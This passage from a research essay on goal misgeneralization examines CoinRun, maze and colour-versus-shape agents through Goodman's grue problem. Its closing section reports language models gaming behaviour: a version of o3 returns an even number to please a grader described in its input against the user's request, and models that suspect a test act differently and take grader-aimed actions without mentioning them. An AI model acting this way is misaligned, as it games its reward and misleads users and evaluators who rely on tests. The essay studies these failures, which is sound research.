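The proposal has a precedent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that in 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already distinguished "benign" from "malign" generalization failures, which correspond to capability failures and goal misgeneralization respectively. The same year, Jan Leike and colleagues used an even more neutral term, "reward-result gap", for the difference between the objective that designers had trained a model on and the one that its behaviour seemed to serve. Langosco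 and colleagues mention that term but took "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah of DeepMind. They did so partly to avoid confusion with badly chosen rewards, and not because they thought one way of generalizing was natural.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

Whether the training data themselves could supply an objective standard is a version of a problem philosophers know from Nelson Goodman's work in the 1950s. Goodman invented the word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

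Every emerald examined so far has been green and, since t has not yet arrived, also grue. The record therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. The first hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. One can invent any number of words like "grue", each leading to a different prediction.

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition mentions a time. He defined a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green", which for them means grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The two languages are symmetrical, so neither grammar nor meaning can show which words are fit for making predictions.

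Goodman asked why people treat one conjecture as legitimate and another as absurd when both have the same support. He accepted that nobody can guarantee that emeralds will stay green, as Scorzato (2025) explains in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes a closely related point about machine learning. Logic alone does not force any relationship between the data a system has seen and the data it has not, so every prediction about new data depends on inductive bias.

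A reward function like "grue" for CoinRun could give 10 points for the coin on the 100,000 training levels and 10 points for reaching the right-hand end on every other level. During training, an agent would receive the same points at the same moments under this function as under the real reward function. If two agents, one trained with each function, started with the same network and met the same levels in the same order, with the same random choices, they would end up identical. Under the "grue"-like function, an agent that runs past a displaced coin to the right-hand end of a new level is behaving correctly.

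Goodman also had an explanation for why nobody would write such a reward function. He observed that "green" is much better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have used it, or words for the same things, in many more past predictions. If two hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) offers the further explanation that people notice green things because doing so was useful to their ancestors.

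Entrenchment rules out the two-part reward, but it gives little reason to reject the CoinRun agent's actual proxy goal. "Reach the right-hand end" uses words as ordinary as those in "get the coin". If two conflicting hypotheses are equally well supported and neither is better entrenched, Goodman's rules license neither. A person who has played platform games may see at once that the coin is the point of the level, but that knowledge comes from other games, and a network trained only on CoinRun levels lacks it.

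A network may also generalize using features that people have no words for. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* connects Goodman's problem with the discovery that deep networks rely on some features that people find incomprehensible. An experimenter thinks of "coin" and "right-hand end" as candidate goals, but training may have made different ones available to the agent.

Joe's suspicion is therefore correct for CoinRun, since nothing in its training levels makes the coin the correct generalization. We can still call the coin the natural goal in the sense that most people would probably guess it. This is a fact about people and their experience of games. It can help explain the designers' surprise, but it gives no reason to say the agent reasoned badly.

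### A mistake in the sense of a bug

Byrnes thinks "misgeneralization" is acceptable even if the data contains no standard for correct generalization, because the standard can come from what the designer intended. If a programmer wants her program to do X and it does Y, she can tell a friend that it did the wrong thing, and the friend will understand her to mean wrong according to her specification or the plan in her head. Joe granted that the term can work like "misbehave", but still found it unhelpful for clear communication.

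The comparison is good, but it also shows why the word "misgeneralization" is awkward. When a program has a bug, the computer has usually carried out its instructions exactly, and the programmer looks for the fault in her code. The CoinRun agent likewise did well on its training levels, so its designers should look for the fault in their choice of levels. The phrase "the agent misgeneralized" suggests instead that the agent drew a bad inference from adequate evidence.

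Byrnes's reading of "mis-" also requires a programmer. Langosco and colleagues illustrate proxy goals with human evolution, the same example Soares uses against the term "misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues write that evolution optimizes for genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Soares could accept all of this, because it requires only that food and love used to go together with having descendants, not that anybody had a concept of fitness. But evolution had no intentions for contraception to violate, so Byrnes's sense of "mis-" doesn't apply to it, even though the idea of a proxy does.

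Another commenter defended the term by arguing that only the attributed goal misgeneralizes, which implies nothing about any goal inside the system. During training, an observer could model the CoinRun agent as pursuing the coin, the right-hand side or reward. Once the coin moves, "it pursues the coin" no longer fits the agent's behaviour. The commenter compared this to an image classifier that was trained to recognise huskies but detects snow.

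This defence answers Soares's point about the primates, since an observer can ascribe a goal to an animal that has no concept of it. But it implies that if anything misgeneralized in this sense, it was the observer's model of the agent. "Reach the right-hand end" predicts the agent's behaviour in both training and the test, so that goal generalized well. The observer's description, "it pursues the coin", stopped predicting the behaviour in the test. Langosco and colleagues have the same difficulty when they write that the CoinRun agent competently achieves its behavioural objective and, in the same sentence, that this objective misgeneralizes.

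Langosco and colleagues defend the category as well as the name, arguing that goal misgeneralization, like the failures caused by adversarial inputs, has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. They give two necessary conditions. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise simple action sequences. Some proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it in the test. Whether the agent then learns the proxy depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal because they use simpler features or give the agent more frequent feedback.

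The two conditions that Langosco and colleagues identify as causes of misgeneralization help to separate a misgeneralizing agent from an unskilled one, but not from a successful one. Correlation is symmetrical, so an agent that happened to learn to pursue coins on the ordinary levels would have trained under the same conditions. These conditions make the training record ambiguous, and the outcome then depends on whether inductive bias happens to favour what the designers wanted.

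Their argument from distinct problems is more convincing. Designers have good reason to treat an agent that skilfully does the wrong thing differently from one that acts incompetently, because only the skilful one can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes. A category can be useful even if it depends on somebody's purposes. For example, "weed" is not a botanical category, but a gardener who wants lettuces is right to group nettles and thistles together as weeds.

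### How much support the intended goal has

The objection applies more strongly to experiments where only the designer's wishes favour the intended goal than to those where the training data or the written reward function also supports it.

| Experiment | Did the training rewards favour the intended goal over the proxy? | Does the written reward function favour it in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | Yes | Yes |
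| CoinRun | No | Yes |
| Yellow-line maze | No | No, if read literally |

In Monster Gridworld, agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, although the training data contained enough information to tell the goals apart. Shields never earned points themselves and helped only by preventing losses to monsters. A good enough learner could have worked out that shields lose their value when no monsters remain. It would still be projecting from past cases, and somebody could invent a "grue" reward function that starts rewarding shields after the twenty-fifth step. But people reject this kind of hypothesis everywhere else, so the "mis-" in "misgeneralization" is fairly easy to justify here.

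The DeepMind researchers nevertheless chose in advance which goal would count as the wrong one. According to their companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, they wanted an agent that would keep collecting shields because shields had been so important in training. Getting clean results took a good deal of adjustment. In one early version, the agent ran away from the monsters without picking up shields, and the researchers stopped this by making the monsters faster. The experiment shows that this kind of misgeneralization can occur, but not how often it would occur in environments that nobody had adjusted to produce it.

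In CoinRun, the written reward function is the only basis for treating the coin, rather than the end of the level, as the goal. Anyone can check this by running the game's code on a test level, so the standard is public and precise, and does not depend on what the designers remember wanting. But the agent never had access to the code, only to the points it received in training.

One commenter on Soares's post, who quotes the formal definition of goal misgeneralization as "our definition", calls it flawed in many ways. The commenter finds it "generally sketchy" to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution, but knows of no alternative without flaws of similar size. The extension is harmless in a video game, because the code assigns a score to every state. It is more doubtful for other training objectives. Another commenter gives the example of predicting the next word in text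 written by people, an objective that has no meaning where no such text exists.

Human feedback makes the standard even less definite. The companion post discusses InstructGPT, which gave advice on robbing a grocery store, and proposes classifying such cases by whether the people who rated its answers would have preferred a polite refusal. If they would have, the advice was goal misgeneralization. Otherwise it was specification gaming, in which the feedback itself is at fault. When the DeepMind researchers asked InstructGPT's developers, the developers guessed that some raters would have given such answers high scores and others low ones. If so, the feedback contains no single standard that the model could have missed.

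The yellow-line maze is the most extreme example of this. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to move through mazes to a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. They then tested it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, where it had to choose between matching the original target's shape and matching its colour. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually chose the gem. It did so 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

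An agent with no preference would have chosen the gem about half the time, so the figure is good evidence that colour affected this agent's behaviour more than shape did, but not that the agent made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues write that the result is goal misgeneralization "if" the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. They include it to show that ambiguity can arise between two visual features, as it can between a visual feature and a position.

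In the first version of the experiment, which used other objects, jbkjr and Langosco trained an agent on a yellow gem and tested it with a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. They comment that when the training reward has no straightforward generalization, the agent's inductive biases determine how its objective generalizes. This nearly concedes Joe's point for both mazes. It also implies that other cases, presumably including CoinRun, do have a straightforward generalization, which Goodman's argument calls into question.

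The missing standard also matters for attempts to prevent such failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a training method that favours levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. An agent that ignores displaced cheese has high regret on levels with displaced cheese, so the method selects more of them. In the yellow-line test, a literal reward function gives reward only for yellow lines. The best possible score and the agent's score are then both 0 whichever object it chooses, so its regret is also 0. The method would not favour these mazes until somebody had decided how much reward to give for a yellow gem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they assume a reliable reward signal for the true goal on the levels that distinguish it from the proxy, and they suggest that future work could treat the true goal as underspecified there.

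### Changing what the designer wanted

Changing only the intended goal shows how much of an experiment's conclusion depends on the designer. Suppose CoinRun's designers had wanted an agent that runs to the right-hand end of the level, and had put the coin there only as a marker. With the same network, training levels and test runs, the agent that ran past the coin would be a success, and an agent that turned back for the coin would have the wrong goal.

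Training depends only on the rewards the agent receives. Suppose R₁ rewards the agent for getting the coin, R₂ rewards it for reaching the end, and both give the same reward at the same moment on every training level. Training with either one, from the same starting point and with the same random choices, then produces the same policy π. The policy's scores under R₁ and R₂ can still differ widely on the test levels. Whether π misgeneralized therefore depends on a part of the reward function that had no effect on training.

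The next table applies this change to the conditions in the two main definitions of goal misgeneralization.

| Condition | Designers wanted the coin | Designers wanted the end |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues: reward in the test is low | Yes | No |
| Langosco and colleagues: goals explain the runs better than goal-free rules do | Not calculated for CoinRun | Same value as before |
| Shah and colleagues: the agent behaves well in training | Yes | Yes |
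| Shah and colleagues: behaviour in the test is consistent with some goal other than the intended one | Yes, reaching the end | Probably, for example reaching the wall |
| Shah and colleagues: behaviour in the test is not consistent with the intended goal | Yes | No |
| Shah and colleagues: the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal | Uncertain | Yes |

Changing the designers' goal affects only the low-reward condition in Langosco and colleagues' definition. The comparison between goals and goal-free rules uses the runs and the prior weights, so its result doesn't depend on what the designers wanted. Neither does the ranking of candidate goals, unless the experimenter gives the designers' goal extra prior weight.

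Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent's behaviour does not fit the designer's intended goal, and that the agent could have achieved that goal. The second requirement makes the distinction between a wrong goal and a missing skill depend partly on what the designers wanted. The CoinRun agent could obviously reach the end of a level, but it is hard to establish whether it could have collected displaced coins. If an agent cannot recognise coins, that is a relevant deficiency when its designers want it to collect coins, but not when they want it to go right.

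Abdel Sadek and colleagues' classification of levels also depends on which goal the designers want, because it treats the two goals unequally. Suppose the only path to the corner of a maze goes past the cheese, and a run continues after the mouse reaches the cheese. Every policy that gets to the corner as fast as possible also gets to the cheese as fast as possible. So this level does not distinguish the goals if the designers want the cheese, but it does if they want the corner, because a mouse could go straight to the cheese and stay there.

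Another goal can replace the intended one without altering the experiment only if it agrees with every reward given in training. Ordinary goals meet this condition in CoinRun, but in Monster Gridworld only a goal as artificial as "grue" would. If the designers of Monster Gridworld had wanted shields for their own sake, they would have needed a reward function that rewarded shields. The agents would then have received different rewards, and training would probably have produced different agents. If the designers had wanted shields but kept the original rewards, the feedback would have been at fault, and the case would be specification gaming.

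One also cannot reinterpret the training of CoinRun agents as training to go right if some levels had randomly placed coins, because on those levels a reward for reaching the end would have differed from the reward for getting the coin. A few such levels therefore change what the agent learns and also make the training data support the intended goal, which would otherwise be only the designer's preference.

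In the yellow-line maze, by contrast, almost any intention is compatible with the training record.

| What the designers wanted | The agent's choice of the yellow gem |
|---|---|
| Yellow objects | Success |
| Diagonal lines | Goal misgeneralization |
| Only objects that are both yellow and diagonal lines | Neither: both test objects are wrong |

### What the objection changes

Soares feared that the word "misgeneralization" would lead people to expect smarter systems to solve the problem. This expectation has some basis in Monster Gridworld, where a better learner might have worked out from its rewards that shields were no longer useful. But in CoinRun the rewards fit both goals equally well, so even a smarter system could not learn from them to prefer the coin. A system that already knew a great deal about people might guess that its designers wanted the coin. But Soares distinguishes understanding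 what designers want from caring about it, and the guess would affect the system's behaviour only if it was already trying to do what they wanted.

The objection therefore shows that an agent that "misgeneralized" did not necessarily draw the wrong conclusion from its training, at least in experiments where the training rewards fit both goals. It is also a reason not to add up misgeneralization rates across experiments as though they measured one kind of error. Missing the coin breaks a written rule, but choosing the yellow gem is an error only if someone specifies that the goal was to reach a line.

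The objection does not affect the attribution of goals. The CoinRun agent heads for the right-hand end, and the maze agent follows colour more than shape. These are claims about behaviour, which further tests can support or refute regardless of what the designers wanted. The objection also does not make the behaviour any less dangerous. A system that competently pursues something other than what its deployers want can do them great harm, even if it never made a mistake by any standard it had access to.

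Experimenters can answer most of the objection by stating where their standard comes from. For CoinRun, they can report that the written reward function rewards reaching the coin in the test, but that the coin was at the end of every training level. For the yellow-line maze, they can report the 89% as a preference for colour over shape, and leave out "mis-" unless the designers had specified beforehand which of the two they wanted.

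## What repeated tests of game-playing agents show about their goals

Researchers who agree that the CoinRun agent did not learn to pursue coins still disagree about how to describe what it did learn. Langosco and colleagues call its goal "move right". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as going to the end of the level. The agent might also have been heading for the wall, as Langosco and colleagues mention, or for the place where the coin lay in training. These descriptions predict the same run on the usual test levels, because the right-hand end of the level, the wall and the coin's old location are all in the same place. A test that distinguishes between the descriptions has to put these in different places.

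### A wall that the agent could walk through

Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. An agent whose goal was to be beside the wall, or where the coin used to lie, should stop there or come back, while one whose goal was to go right should carry on. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so its true rate of stopping on such levels is unlikely to be above about 3%.

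The result counts against the wall or the coin's original location as the agent's goal, and against the end of the level if the wall marks the end. However, an agent that aimed for the wall might still overshoot it and lack the skill to find its way back. In training, every level finished when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the network had no reason to learn to stop there and never saw the far side of a wall. "Move right" is the only candidate goal on the list that predicts all 114 runs without further assumptions.

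### The part of the network that valued the wall

The training method used a network with two outputs, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. The learning algorithm used the critic's estimates to calculate whether a move turned out better than expected.

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from CoinRun levels. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimates, which were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The researchers also mapped which pixels affected the estimates most and found that the end wall had at least as strong an effect as the coin. They caution that the coin might still matter somewhat. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked at about the 35th step, when the agent stood just to the left of the wall before walking through it.

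The actor's behaviour fits "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "move to the wall". For predicting behaviour, the actor's goal has to count as the agent's, because an engineer could delete the critic after training and every move would stay the same. It is also doubtful that the critic's output expresses a goal at all. It is a forecast, and it was right on the training levels, where an agent beside the wall was about to receive 10 points.

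The critic would matter again if training continued, because its estimates would help shape the actor. Langosco and colleagues point out that the mismatch could cause problems even with a perfect critic, because the actor may still learn something else. An experimenter who infers a goal from the critic is therefore answering a different question from one who infers it from the agent's play.

### An agent that is not quite blind to coins

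"Move right" does not completely describe the agent either. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. Their real agent was less likely than this blind agent to reach the end without hitting the coin, even when the coin had been at the end of every training level.

This seems to conflict with the test by Shah and colleagues, who hid the coin from their own agent and saw hardly any change in its average reward. The two groups trained separate agents and measured different things, so their results may both be correct. The count by Langosco and colleagues would also fall if a coin in an odd place made the agent die or get stuck more often, even if the coin didn't attract it at all. The agent may still be slightly drawn to coins. The comparison casts doubt on the stronger claim, common in retellings of the experiment, that the agent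 ignores the coin altogether.

### Keys in the maze and keys on the screen

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collected every key before it opened the last chest, even when keys were plentiful. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests. Collecting every key first reduced the agent's total training reward, because later rewards counted for slightly less than earlier ones.

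Several other goals fit this behaviour about as well. The agent might want to gather every key and then open every chest, or it might value both keys and chests, but keys somewhat more. The published description is hard to refute because the word "sometimes" allows almost any number of visits to chests.

In the same experiment, the top right corner of the screen showed pictures of the keys the agent already held. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of a run trying to reach those pictures and left chests unopened. An agent that wanted to have keys had no reason to do this, because it already had those keys. The behaviour makes better sense if the agent heads for anything on the screen that looks like a key. In training, keys in the maze were scarce and going to them led to reward, so "collect keys" and "go to key-shaped patches" required nearly the same moves.

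Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same over-collecting in their own version of the game, so it evidently does not depend on one program or one set of graphics. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test had 10 keys and 3 chests.

### A mouse with more than one goal

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot in a corner region, and made the region larger for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is surprising because in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels had removed most of the problem.

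Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the behaviour and internals of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In training, the cheese had always been within the top right 5 by 5 squares. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside that region and the mouse had to choose, at some junction, between the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner.

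The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. "Go to the corner" is therefore wrong as a description of this network, and so is "get the cheese". Mini and colleagues asked whether the choice was random or followed from the layout. They fitted a statistical model to 80% of the mazes and used it to predict the rest from three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right-hand corner;
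- the number of steps from the junction to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese.

The model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so using the three distances removed a little over a third of the errors. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to it and close to the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

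This description was tested on mazes that weren't used to fit it, which matters because a description with several goals can fit almost anything. Its predictions were wrong in more than one maze in six. In some mazes the mouse went neither to the cheese nor to the corner.

A mouse that planned the quickest route would consider only the number of steps, so the third distance, which is measured in a straight line even if walls stand in the way, should make no difference to it. Mini and colleagues take the influence of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing nearby cheese sets off the pursuit. The evidence for this is thin. Leaving that distance out of the model lowers its accuracy only to 81.7%. In 13 networks trained with corner regions of different sizes, the other two distances always had effects in the same direction, while straight-line distance had no effect in three networks and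 the opposite effect in another.

### Looking inside the network

The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns a picture into a move. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids, found 11 that had high values where the cheese was, and tested those 11 in several ways.

They replaced the 11 grids with those from another maze. The most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The 11 grids therefore affect the mouse mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

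They also raised one activation, out of 32,768, at a chosen spot. The mouse often went towards that spot and ignored the real cheese, though less reliably when the spot was far from its usual route to the corner. The researchers measured the effect as the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they changed one grid and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese at the target had a stronger effect, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

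An agent that passes by its intended goal may fail to recognise it or may not be drawn to it, and its behaviour did not show which. The grids marked the cheese even in places where it had never been during training, so failure to see the cheese is unlikely to be the main reason this network leaves it. Nobody has found a comparable coin detector in the CoinRun agent on levels with displaced coins, so this conclusion may not apply to that agent.

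However, the network's internals do not amount to a list of goals. Mini and colleagues recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the mouse seek cheese less, and in most cases it behaved much as if the cheese had been hidden. Adding the change had no effect. Adding a similar change for the corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did nothing. If the network held one adjustable strength for each goal, adding and subtracting should both have worked in both cases.

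Some policies can be read directly, but reading every rule does not settle how to classify a failure. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained a policy in the form of a decision tree, a short series of if-then rules, in a world where the goal was always in the same place. When the goal or the lava in the way moved, the policy got stuck. Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization, but by the definitions used here it is a capability failure, because a policy that gets stuck has lost its skill.

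### What 1,000 agents saw in a yellow line

The agent in the yellow-line maze chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time, so it seemed to follow colour more than shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes.

They first looked at what the original agent could see. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a 64 by 64 picture. In a large maze, one square shrinks to two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth. When an object remained visible, it was one to four pixels in size. The red line also contained a few yellow pixels, and the gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line.

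This changes what the 89% means. Suppose an agent with no preference between the two objects goes to whichever one it can see, and picks at random if it sees both or neither. Suppose also that the shrinking erases each object independently of the other.

- It sees only the gem in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of mazes.
- It sees only the line in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.
- It sees both or neither in the remaining 50%, and takes the gem in half of those.

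Such an agent would choose the gem in about 65% of mazes. The original agent's 89% is well above that, but the gap is much smaller than the gap between 89% and 50%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original finding relatively weak for this reason. They add that an agent whose target is often invisible may learn a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall.

Shrinking the picture probably does not explain the cheese result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a picture, and those agents also went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

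### The same training with a different seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version of the game. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, and the objects had pure colours and kept their shapes when shrunk. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. This let them train 100 agents by the same procedure, changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The seed determined the network's starting values and which levels the agent trained on.

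Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent on 1,000 new levels. They measured skill by episode length. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random needed 96. They measured preference by the share of levels in which the agent reached one object before the other. They did not expect this share to reach 100%, because an agent on its way to one object sometimes steps on the other. When the second object was invisible, agents stepped on it about 20% of the time, so the researchers count 80% as a full preference.

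The researchers first replicated the original result. Most of the 100 agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost their skill.

"Follows colour more than shape" cannot cover these results. A green line is no more yellow than a red one, so an agent that cared about yellow should have treated the two alike. The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from how the agent receives colours. A screen picture consists of three grids of brightness values, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects look like this:

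| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (in training) | Bright | Bright | Dark |
| Yellow gem | Bright | Bright | Dark |
| Red line | Bright | Dark | Dark |
| Green line | Dark | Bright | Dark |
| Blue line | Dark | Dark | Bright |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and all three solutions earn full reward in training. An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line on a black background, so when the choice is between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour. When the line is green, the same agent can see both objects. If it then goes to the line, it seems to prefer shape, even though it finds objects the same way in both tests.

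To check this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line should be the ones relying on the green channel, so they should also favour the yellow gem over the red line, and they tended to. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected.

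Another experiment does not fit the researchers' explanation well. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red channel, then offered them a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line looks exactly like the training line in the red channel, so agents that used this channel should have gone to it. About half went to the gem instead, which the researchers say they cannot explain.

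The channel account is also inferred from behaviour, since no one examined the networks' internals for a green detector. Blanking one channel of the image during a test would be a more direct check. Still, the study rules out "go to yellow things" as a general description of these agents. A better description is something like "go to what is bright in this channel, especially if it is a line". An experimenter would probably not have listed that as a candidate goal, because people do not see the three colour channels separately.

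### Nearly 300 agents and 24 objects

In a more recent experiment, Brown and Young found that shape affected agents' choices more than colour did on average, the opposite of the earlier conclusion. They extended their set of 108 maze agents to 298, partly by adding objects that earned no reward during training. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which came in four colours and six shapes.

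One likely reason for the difference is that shapes were easier to see. Each square of these mazes was 16 pixels wide in the agent's picture, compared with two or three in the largest of the original mazes. The colours differed too, since red, green and blue each used a single channel. Preferences also varied widely between agents, which the average does not show. An agent trained to reach red crosses went mostly for crosses of any colour, while one trained to reach red diamonds went mostly for red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. So even within one study, there is no general answer to whether these agents follow colour or shape.

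Brown and Young also tested whether an agent's choices hang together. They gave each object a score s and assumed that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If two objects have equal scores, the agent is equally likely to pick either one. The larger the difference, the more reliably it picks the object with the higher score. For each agent, 24 scores must reproduce the results for 276 pairs of objects, which would be impossible if the agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of cases.

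The agents' consistent choices are good support for the view that a goal is what predicts behaviour in new situations. Training did not require them to choose consistently between objects that had never appeared together, and some of the colours and shapes were new to them. But the scores describe a ranking of two dozen objects, and "It wants red crosses" at best identifies only the object at the top of such a ranking.

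The agents' training histories also affected their preferences. Agents that trained on one object and then, in a second stage, on another still favoured features of the first object, even when the second stage had never rewarded those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents favoured that feature more strongly and learned less about the new ones. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 87.71% of cases, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage. Two agents can therefore have the same final task, perform it equally well and still favour different things in a new maze.

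### From one agent to a training method

Brown and Young trained one agent for each training history, with a single seed. They argue that the many similar histories in their set partly make up for this. That argument is reasonable for averages, such as the overall influence of shape, but weaker for claims about a single history, because the agents that responded differently to the green line were trained identically except for the seed.

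Rare results are even harder to detect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. White is bright in all three colour channels, so it allows more solutions. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. A strong preference measured over 1,000 levels is not a fluke, but a search through this many results will also turn up some oddities by chance. The researchers dismiss one agent's circular preferences as almost certainly a statistical accident.

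If one training run in 500 produces an unusual agent, an experimenter needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Those runs would take about 1,000 hours of computing in the simplified maze and 60,000 hours in the original.

The 114 passes through the wall and the 102 choices behind the 89% are counts of runs, and more runs of the same network give evidence only about that network. To support a claim about the training method, researchers need to test more networks. Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds, and the first 100 agents in the simplified maze mostly matched their result when the line was red. But those 100 agents differed from one another when the line was green. Agents can be trained identically and behave the same way in the first test that separates the possible goals, yet have learned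 different goals that only another test reveals.

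## Tests on language models that change what the model believes

As the example of the medical AI showed, predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing its beliefs as well as its goal. Beliefs hardly mattered in the game experiments, because the CoinRun agent responds to what is on the screen and has no beliefs about who is scoring it. Language models, however, learn from text that includes accounts of how AI companies train and test such models, and they can use this knowledge to work out what a task is for. Their behaviour in a test therefore depends partly on what they believe about the test.

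### Why moving the coin is no longer enough

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes a test in which a user asks for a random odd number. The request includes a block of data describing a *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's answers. This grader rewards even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, decided to satisfy the grader and returned 4.

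Other models reacted differently to similar notes. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, interpreted the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. In another transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. So an odd number in the first test would have been ambiguous.

| Goal | Belief about the note | Answer |
|---|---|---|
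| Serve the user | Any | Odd |
| Please the grader | It describes the real grader | Even |
| Please the grader | It is a trap, and the real grader rewards loyalty to the user | Odd |

The equivalent of moving the coin is to state a new preference for the grader, but the model may not believe the statement.

Suppose an agent picks the action a with the highest value of Σ P(s) · U(a, s), where P(s) is the probability it assigns to situation s and U represents its goal. An observer sees only the action, which many combinations of P and U could produce. For example, suppose a model's only goal is a high score, and it assigns probability p to the grader checking for honesty and 1 − p to the grader checking whether the task is finished. If both kinds of success earn the same score, the model will be honest whenever p is above one half. A model whose overriding goal is honesty will be honest whatever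 p is. If a test looks like a test of honesty, p will be high and both models will pass. For this kind of reason, researchers at Google DeepMind warned in November 2025 that observers have to infer a model's beliefs and goals together.

Models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have considered this without being sure of it or acting on it. But OpenAI says that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on some models. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore weak evidence of a good goal.

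Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3 for attempts to please a grader. The models mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without mentioning it. Long reasoning can also be too ambiguous to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning "permits nearly any interpretation" because it speculated at such length about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted.

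### Two copies with opposite beliefs

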